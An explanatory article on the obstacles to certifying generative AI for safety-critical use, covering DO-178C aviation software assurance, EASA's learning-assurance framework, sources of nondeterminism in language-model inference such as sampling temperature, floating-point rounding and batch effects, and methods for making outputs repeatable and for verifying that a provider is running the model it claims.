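# Why generative AI systems are hard to certify: varying outputs, missing training-data records and limited access to models

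## What certification requires of safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces, brakes a car or sets the dose in an infusion pump. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the stated requirements. An airliner needs it before it can carry passengers, and in Europe a new car model needs it before it can go on sale. Assurance is the planned work behind that decision, together with the evidence the work produces. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the US aviation regulator and the industry, defines assurance as providing justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service.

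Generative AI models, which learn from huge collections of examples to produce text, computer code or images, are hard to certify under this system. The same request can produce different answers. Records of a model's training data are often incomplete or secret. Outside assessors can usually see little of how a developer made a model, even one the developer describes as open source. A writing assistant can be useful despite these problems, but an aircraft component needs supporting evidence to be certified.

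Civil aviation is a good example of what that evidence consists of, because its rules are detailed and decades old. Cars and medical devices have their own software standards (ISO 26262 and IEC 62304). These use different names for the grades, but they also generally require developers to produce more evidence when the possible harm is worse.

### Where the assurance level comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, sorts "failure conditions" into five classes and gives an acceptable probability for each. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has a matching set of software levels, from A for the most severe class to E for the least:

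| Class of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
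| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the rough arithmetic behind this figure. Suppose the aim is less than one accident from system failures in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the risk equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

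The figure of one hundred is an assumption, and the FAA does not treat the result as exact. It may accept a calculation within a factor of three of the target, and it regards a design that meets the target as offering "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A separate FAA rule requires that no single failure result in a catastrophe, and an applicant cannot avoid that rule by calculating that the failure is improbable.

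For hardware, engineers reach such small numbers by multiplying the likelihoods of separate failures. In one FAA example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one part has already failed unnoticed, and a second part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A catastrophe occurs only if both parts fail, so its rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This works because engineers can estimate how often physical parts fail, and because the two failures are independent.

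Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a second identical computer gives no protection against them. Developers traditionally found such errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex systems, the FAA says exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. Developers also cannot run the software long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ statistically. Applicants may therefore use *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity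 of a possible malfunction determines how rigorous this work must be.

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to software only indirectly. If an analysis of the aircraft finds that a function's malfunction would be catastrophic, the system that performs the function must meet 10⁻⁹ as a whole, and its software will normally get Level A. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any of its levels, and nobody afterwards measures whether the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Authorities judge the program mainly by how its developers made and checked it.

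A fair objection is that this substitutes a proxy for what people care about. The main reply is the safety record. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that was working as specified pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The certification process is good at making a program match its requirements, but it protects less well against requirements that are wrong.

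### One requirement, from sentence to aircraft

RTCA, the American standards body, first published DO-178 in 1981 and the current version, DO-178C, in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The standard is not law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to satisfy the rules on airborne software. The European counterpart of that document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), does the same. It allows an applicant to choose another method if that method ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

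One example is a system that must warn the pilots when the aircraft sinks below 500 feet with its wheels still up. A real warning of this kind would probably get a middle level, but in this example the safety analysis puts it at Level A, which requires every kind of evidence.

Testers cannot yet use "Warn below 500 feet" because it doesn't specify whether the height is above the ground or above sea level, whether the warning comes on at exactly 500 feet, how quickly it must come on, or what should happen if the altimeter sends invalid data. The developers settle these points in a *high-level requirement*, such as "When the radio altimeter reading is valid and below 500 feet, and the landing gear is up, the software shall switch on the warning within half a second."

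*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) describes the next steps. Developers break the high-level requirements into low-level requirements and a software architecture, write source code from these, and turn it into an executable program. For the warning, a low-level requirement would specify the variable that holds the altitude and how often the program reads it. The code might contain a single decision: reading valid AND altitude below 500 AND gear up.

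At each step, the developers record links in both directions between high-level and low-level requirements, between low-level requirements and lines of code, and between every requirement and the tests that check it. This practice is called **traceability**. In Sherifi's account, every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. Following the links forwards shows that the wheels-up condition was not forgotten, and following them backwards shows that all the code in the program was asked for. If, years later, the aircraft maker decides on 400 feet instead of 500, the links identify the code, tests and documents that someone has to review.

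The aircraft runs the compiled program, not the source code, so developers test the compiled program. At Level A, they must also account for any instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to any line of source code.

Testers derive the tests from the requirements. A tester enters altitudes of 501, 500 and 499 feet, then 499 with the gear down, then 499 with the altimeter reading marked invalid, and compares each result with the expected one written down beforehand. These tests are repeatable because the program gives the same output whenever the input and starting state are the same. Testers therefore don't need to run the 499-foot case a thousand times and report how often the warning came on. A pass in the laboratory is also evidence about the copy that later flies. If a test fails, an engineer can reproduce the failure and look for its cause. After a change to the program,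 any difference in the results comes from that change.

Passing every test still leaves a gap, since the tests may have missed part of the program. **Structural coverage** measures how much of the code and its decision logic the tests exercised, and DO-178C asks for more of it as the level rises:

- At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. One test that triggers the warning would do for the line that switches it on.
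- At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. That takes two tests, one with the warning and one without.
- At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The decision has three conditions. Four tests are enough: one with all three true, and then one for each condition with only that condition false. Trying every combination would take eight.

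Sherifi writes that measuring coverage helps to find unintended functionality, dead code and missing requirements. Suppose a programmer added a branch that mutes the warning during maintenance and never removed it. No requirement mentions the branch, so no test based on the requirements runs it, and the coverage report lists it as code that never ran. The developers then have to delete it, write the missing requirement and test it, or justify leaving it in. Coverage doesn't reveal errors in the requirements themselves, so if the requirement should have been 600 feet, the program could have complete coverage and still do the wrong thing.

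All this evidence applies to one version of the software, and **configuration control** keeps it linked to that version. Developers assign a version identifier to each requirement, source file, test and tool setting, and a part number to the finished program. For software that mechanics can load into equipment already on the aircraft, the FAA wants the part number to be verifiable after loading. When developers modify approved software, they perform a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and what they must verify again.

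The last element is review. People check the requirements, design, code and test results, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must check many of these items. The developer submits some documents to the FAA, including a plan and a final summary, and keeps the rest, which the FAA can ask to see. An inspector who doubts the 499-foot test can see the test, its result, the code it exercised and the record of who reviewed them. Inspectors do not read everything, but the developer has to assume that they might read any part of it.

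### What a generative model is

Every part of this chain relies on people having written down what the program should do and how it does it, even when the program is complex. With a generative model, no one has written down how it produces its outputs.

Large language models, the most familiar generative models, work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Ordinary software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more of these rounds. Running a trained model to produce an output is called *inference*.

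The scores come from a long series of multiplications and additions that combine the input with the model's *weights*, which number in the billions in most current language models. The weights come from *training* rather than from a programmer's choices. A training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions reasonably well. Agogino and colleagues define a machine-learnt model as a mathematical formula that results from applying learning algorithms to data. Their recommendations are for static models, whose weights stay fixed after training. Most language models in use are also static in this sense, so changing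 weights are not the usual reason their answers vary.

If a good language model is told that the aircraft is at 499 feet with its wheels up and is asked whether the pilots need a warning, it will very probably answer yes, but it is hard to show why, or that it always will. No weight in the model represents the 500-foot limit. According to Sherifi, one of the main difficulties for certification is that one cannot trace a learned model's layers, neurons, weights and lines of code directly to specific requirements. Code coverage also helps little, because the code that runs the model is a fairly short program of arithmetic, and almost any input exercises most of it.

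How much an assessor can examine also depends on how the developer releases the model. A *hosted* model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send requests and receive answers, but the provider keeps the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines, but the developer may keep the training data and code secret. A *fully open* model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Companies often call models "open source" when they are only open-weight.

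A generative model can affect certification even if it is not on board the aircraft. Engineers may use one as a tool, for instance to draft the code for the altitude warning. People can then review and test the draft like any other code. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that a tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If a safety-related activity depends on the output without such a check, the tool should need approval at a level that matches the risk.

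### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

For components that learn from data, EASA proposes to collect evidence from the learning process itself. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole but accepts that the usual methods need significant changes for the learned parts. It adds *learning assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component should satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise (perform well on data that was not used in training) and be robust (keep performing well when inputs are noisy or unusual). Specifying a level of performance is the biggest departure from DO-178C, because a learned component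 gets a score, while the code for the 500-foot warning either meets its requirement or does not.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests, each of which checks the work at the same level on the left. EASA's version for learned components adds a second V to form a W. One V covers the data and training, and the other covers turning the trained model into a working part of the aircraft.

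A camera-based landing aid, one of EASA's worked examples, shows what the extra V contains. The developers first state what the component must do and under what conditions, such as which kinds of runway, light and weather. This range of conditions is its *operational design domain*. They collect and label pictures that represent the whole range, and divide them into sets. In Agogino and colleagues' terms, training data are used to build the model, validation data to tune it, and test data to evaluate the result. The developers then train the model and verify the learning process. The second V begins when they convert the trained model into a program that runs on the aircraft's own computer. They verify that program and integrate it. The data and the learning are then checked independently, and finally the whole component is checked against its requirements.

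The second round of verification is needed because the model used in flight differs slightly from the one that comes out of training. Converting the model to run on a smaller or different computer can alter its arithmetic. Agogino and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of performance at three points: during the model's development, when development is complete, and after conversion into executable form.

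It is less clear how far anyone can trust the method. In 2024, EASA said that it would at first accept no components trained on labelled examples at Levels A or B, because experience was limited and accepted ways to meet some of the objectives did not yet exist. It would accept components trained on unlabelled data only at Level D. Agogino and colleagues list relevant and necessary kinds of evidence but leave open how much would be sufficient for a given criticality. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into learning-assurance evidence and keep the two traceable to each other.

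These papers all cover fairly narrow networks, each with a defined task and a data set that the developer assembled for it. Large language models are further from certification. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, and then often by reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards good outputs. Issue 02 sets only initial objectives for unlabelled data and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) put out for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In September the agency still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss with authorities and industry.

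There is a more basic difficulty, which broader guidance will not remove. EASA told the September conference that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Learning assurance takes this seriously, and so it needs an applicant who has the data, or at least good records of them, and who controlled the training or can find out how it went. A company that builds a product on somebody else's generative model usually has neither. It is short of the old kind of evidence because the model is learned, and short of the new kind because another company did the teaching. For a function like the altitude warning, the three obstacles bear on the evidence as follows:

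| Obstacle | Evidence it weakens | What happens to the 500-foot warning |
|---|---|---|
| Varying outputs | Repeatable tests | A pass at 499 feet does not settle what the next run at 499 feet will produce |
| Missing training-data records | Traceability | Nobody can follow the behaviour back to the data behind it, or list what to check again after retraining |
| Limited access to the model | Review and structural coverage | The assessor cannot inspect how the developer built the model, or measure which parts of it the tests exercised |

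## Why the same input can produce different outputs

The tests of the 500-foot warning work because the program gives one answer for each input, whereas a language model can give several. Developers usually have the software around the model choose tokens partly at random to make the text more varied. Even without this randomness, the model's scores can differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers. The randomness is fairly easy to control, but controlling the rounding differences takes more work and slows the model down.

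### Randomness by design

The software around a language model turns the model's token scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer or user chooses.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a small example. A customer-service agent, meaning a language model that can also take actions through other software, has four candidate tokens for its next step:

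| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens. At T = 2, the agent would deny the request about one time in twelve.

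To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number. At T = 1, anything below 0.637 means looking up the order, anything from there to 0.839 means escalating, and so on. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence, so with the same probabilities it also gives the same tokens. A tester who controls the seed can therefore repeat a test even at a high temperature, provided the server's software also samples consistently. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the standard sampling function in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, gave varying results when the server handled several requests together. The developers replaced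 it with one that always draws the same sample for the same scores and seed.

The other option is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. A fixed rule breaks exact ties. This procedure involves no chance, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

In practice, setting a model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its outputs identical. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that this setting greatly reduces variation without removing it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that even at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls", meaning across requests to Anthropic's service.

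### Why rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates the resulting rounding with an imaginary computer that keeps three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but this computer would round the result to 1,250.

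Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens when the numbers differ enough in size. For example, the exact answer to (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 is 0.1, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The computer does the addition in brackets first, and the exact sum has 22 digits. The usual format holds about 16, so the sum is rounded to 1e20 and the 0.1 is lost. Subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. With 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20), the large numbers cancel first and the computer gets 0.1.

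The results of less extreme sums also depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab had a computer add eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers were 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives, which add up to exactly zero. The computer got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, so for most purposes nobody would notice the differences.

Language models are more exposed to rounding errors than this example suggests, because they usually run in shorter number formats to save memory and time. The most common is BF16, which stores a number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so 1.00012 becomes 1. The model computes each token's score through a very long chain of additions, in which small differences can accumulate.

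### How other people's requests affect the result

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, and a common explanation for why that order changes between identical requests is the hardware. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. If the cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order.

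Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage and argues that it misses the main cause. Some GPU programs do add numbers in order of arrival, but the ones that compute a language model's scores normally don't. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time, down to the last bit, even though the chip was rounding and working in parallel. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, also write that the relevant programs do not add numbers in order of arrival.

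In He's account, the amount of other work the server is doing changes. A server handles many requests together in a *batch* because this uses the GPU more efficiently, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. The small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called *kernels*, divide up their work differently for different batch sizes.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show how this changes a sum. Suppose a kernel has to add a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only row, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits it. One core computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the kernel then adds the two results. If there are four rows, every core already has enough to do, so one core adds the whole row from left to right. With the row 1e20, 0, −1e20, 0.1, the two methods give different answers:

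- Split between two cores, the sum is (1e20 + 0) + (−1e20 + 0.1). The 0.1 disappears in the second bracket, and the total is 0.
- From left to right, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 arrives, and the total is 0.1.

Each method gives the same answer every time. The result changes only because other rows were there. *Batch invariance* is the property that this cannot happen, and most fast kernels lack it. He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and one entry in the result differed by 1,669. (Some of the products in each sum were about a million, so the numbers were unusually large.)

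This explains how a system can be deterministic to its operator and unpredictable to its users. An operator who replayed exactly the same traffic would get the same outputs, but a user sees only their own request and has no control over the others.

He also tested this explanation on a complete model, Alibaba's large open-weight Qwen3-235B. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Together with the matrix test, this is strong evidence that varying batches cause most of the variation on an ordinary server. It doesn't contradict the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose.

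The distinction matters for certification because designers can remove this source of variation from an aircraft's onboard computer that handles one request at a time. The computer has no other users, so they can keep the batch fixed. If the cause were parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, any parallel chip would be suspect.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the most probable token is well ahead of the next one. A rounding difference can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run.

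The chosen word then becomes part of the input for every later step, so two runs that choose different words continue from different texts. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the texts kept splitting until there were 80 versions.

Gond and colleagues measured this drift by running 350 real user prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, first one at a time and then while the server was handling several requests together. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that they had little in common, and for most prompts the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long.

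A different word is often harmless in an essay, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent it can mean a different action, such as escalating a complaint instead of looking up the order. They also warn that an agent's input may only look the same. If the agent searches the web or reads a database, the page or record may have changed since the last run, and fixing the random seed can't prevent that.

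The scores can also change with the type of GPU, the version of its software and the way the kernels are written, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The paper also identifies a cause in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In some designs, an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so other users' requests can affect which experts process a token. This can change the scores more than rounding does, because the calculation then uses different weights.

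### How large the variation is

Yuan and colleagues give the clearest figures on how the variation affects test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, using both greedy decoding and random sampling. For greedy decoding, they ran each model in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the experiment in BF16, FP16 (16 bits, slightly more precise than BF16) and FP32 (32 bits, with about seven significant decimal digits).

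The table gives the standard deviations across the twelve set-ups for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first model is a *reasoning* model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, and the second is an ordinary chat model.

| Number format | Reasoning model: accuracy | Reasoning model: answer length | Chat model: accuracy | Chat model: answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
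| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 0 | 48 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's summary describes the largest figures as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length, but they are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. However, AIME'24 is so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point.

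The text of the answers varied much more than that smaller figure indicates. In BF16, the reasoning model's text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. Each set-up usually got about the same number of answers right, but an engineer who needs to reproduce one particular answer would often fail. The reasoning model could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the chat model, so it had many more chances to reach a near tie.

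These experiments changed the hardware as well as the batch. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) kept each model on a single chip and changed the other requests in the batch. They used four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip, and batches of 2 to 16 requests. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each on every set-up and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged.

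For about 90% of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. About 1% of them varied by as much as 5%. The first figure makes the output seem more stable than it is, because most of the ten leading tokens at any step have almost no chance of being selected. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, where more than one token could plausibly be selected.

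Rounding changes a token's probability most when the choice is close, because of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two tokens, the probability of the first depends on the difference between their scores. If rounding moves this difference by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes about 52.5%, while a probability of 99% becomes about 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that the scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, and that the effect was about the same size for all four models and all four chips. They suggest that a tester could estimate how sensitive an answer is from a single run, by counting the steps at which the choice was close. This would find fragile answers with little computation, though it cannot show that the others are safe.

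The two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues compared runs with different neighbouring requests and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared set-ups with different numbers of GPUs and found more in smaller batches. Neither result supports a general rule that small or large batches are safer.

Published figures on variation in hosted models need similar care. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible outcomes across repeated runs. *M-GATE*, citing work by Atıl and colleagues, reports that accuracy varies by a few points across repeated runs. The 70% figure compares the most and least favourable combinations of answers from several runs, while the smaller figure is closer to what a customer would see when running the same test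 twice.

### Ways to make the output repeatable

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. They are slower because they cannot adjust how they divide the work to suit each batch. In He's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, and a better kernel for one of the operations cut that to 42. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that its version took 34% longer than normal on average.

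More recent measurements show that making output repeatable can still slow a server considerably. Gond and colleagues tested a server producing 931 tokens a second for eleven requests. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues tested three much larger models on vLLM, another widely used program for running language models, and found that its batch-invariant mode cut the output rate by up to 74%, enough to make a job take nearly four times as long. These results show that an average from a small model is a poor guide to the slowdown for a large one, but they come from different models, programs and workloads, so they don't show that the method has become slower.

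Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids some of this slowdown by using the ordinary fast kernels and keeping the shape of the work constant instead. It reads each prompt separately, and when generating text it pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits busy servers, because with only one active request nearly all the work goes into the dummy entries.

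LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in short stretches with a fixed order of operations. If a token doesn't match, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The check adds overhead only to requests that require repeatable output.

The next question is whether "deterministic" modes deliver what their name promises. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a strict definition. With a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same random starting state must get scores that are identical to the last bit at every position. They then varied four things that a server may do differently from one run to the next. These are the results for vLLM's batch-invariant mode with one of its standard attention kernels:

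| What differed between the runs | Llama 3.1 8B: identical scores | Gemma 3 4B: identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| The size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether the server processed the text all at once or token by token | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Whether the server reused work from an earlier request | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

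Qin and colleagues found that one program's deterministic mode passed every test with one model but failed some tests in every category with Gemma. One reason for the failures is that a kernel chose its method according to the longest text in the batch, so another request in the batch could still affect the result. The three other deterministic set-ups they tested, one from vLLM and two from SGLang, also had mismatches in every category with Gemma.

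A mismatch in the last bit often doesn't change which token the model chooses, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug. An applicant for certification should still test whether a setting does what its name says, using the exact model and configuration that will go into service.

Their own program, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also comes with computer-checked proofs that neither the server's scheduling nor its reuse of earlier work can change a request's scores. Such proofs are much closer to what certifiers are used to than a test that happened to pass. The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and they cover one GPU and no mixture-of-experts models. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes.

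Higher precision instead makes the differences smaller. The order of addition still matters in FP32, but it rarely changes the leading token. On MATH500, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers differed between set-ups in FP32. Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. That is a large improvement for someone comparing research results, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers, and a certifier would want to know what happens in the remaining cases.

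All these methods work best on fixed hardware and software, and the strict guarantees depend on it. Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both exclude changes of chip, number format and kernel version from their guarantees. An aircraft maker already records and controls such details for conventional software, but the customer of a hosted model usually cannot, and the provider may change them or the model without notice. Support is also limited to certain chips. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists fairly recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel products, and an aircraft computer may use none of them.

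### Checking that a provider ran the stated model

Numerical variation also makes it harder to check whether a provider is running the model it promised. Suppose a customer pays for a particular open-weight model, and the provider saves money by rounding its weights to 4 bits. The customer could run the original model on the same prompt and compare the texts, but a mismatch wouldn't prove that the provider had changed the model, because two runs of the original can also differ.

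Mistakes are as much of a concern as cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. They also cite an evaluation of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2, some of which matched the reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time.

Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids comparing whole texts. The checker takes the provider's text and runs a trusted copy of the model over it, so that one changed word cannot throw off everything after it. At each position, the checker asks which token the trusted copy would have chosen after the same preceding text and with the same random numbers. In the sampling method they study, the software adds a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

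chosen token = the i for which z_i + T × g_i is largest

If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same g_i, so any disagreement must come from the scores. When their tokens differ, the checker calculates how far the provider's token fell short of the winning total. Rounding produces occasional small shortfalls, typically at near ties, while a different model or setting produces more and larger ones. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with averages from set-ups known to be honest.

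More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens of output, the method scored above 0.999 at telling 4-bit versions from honest ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A second version, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. This version requires the provider to send extra data and cannot detect errors in how the software picks tokens from the scores the model gives them.

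Small deviations are harder to find when honest providers use different hardware. With two types of GPU in the honest group, the method had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on a mixture-of-experts model. The checker also needs a trusted copy of the weights. A copy is easy to get for an open-weight model, but only the provider, or an auditor the provider gives access to, can check a private one.

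### What an airborne version must preserve

Rounding also matters in the W-shaped process for learned components, where developers have to show that the properties they verified in a trained model still hold after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describe how precisely a developer can specify a model for this purpose. Each level includes the ones before it:

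1. The mathematics only.
2. The number format as well, including what happens when a number is too large for it.
3. The exact order of every addition and multiplication.
4. The way each operation runs on the hardware, so that the results are identical to the last bit.

Making the converted model match the trained model to the last bit is hard, because the software used for training changes often and doesn't suit aircraft computers. Valot and colleagues argue that an exact match is also unnecessary if the developers can show that the differences are too small to matter. The converted model's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models. If the trained model's error is below the required limit, the conversion can introduce a difference as large as the remaining margin.

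One example is a small network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The largest error allowed was 1.0, and the trained model's largest error on the test data was 0.55, which left a margin of about 0.44 for the conversion. The strictest requirement was for a measure of how well the estimates follow the true values. The trained model scored 0.841 and needed 0.83, which left room for differences of only 0.008, so 0.008 became the limit for the whole conversion.

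On an embedded processor using 32-bit numbers, the converted model never differed from the original by more than 0.0000007 on the test data, less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. An FP16 version also passed. The BF16 version differed by as much as 0.02 and failed. BF16 also failed on Valot and colleagues' other example, a network that estimates the loads on an aircraft. They checked the limit only on test data and left proving that it holds for all inputs to future work.

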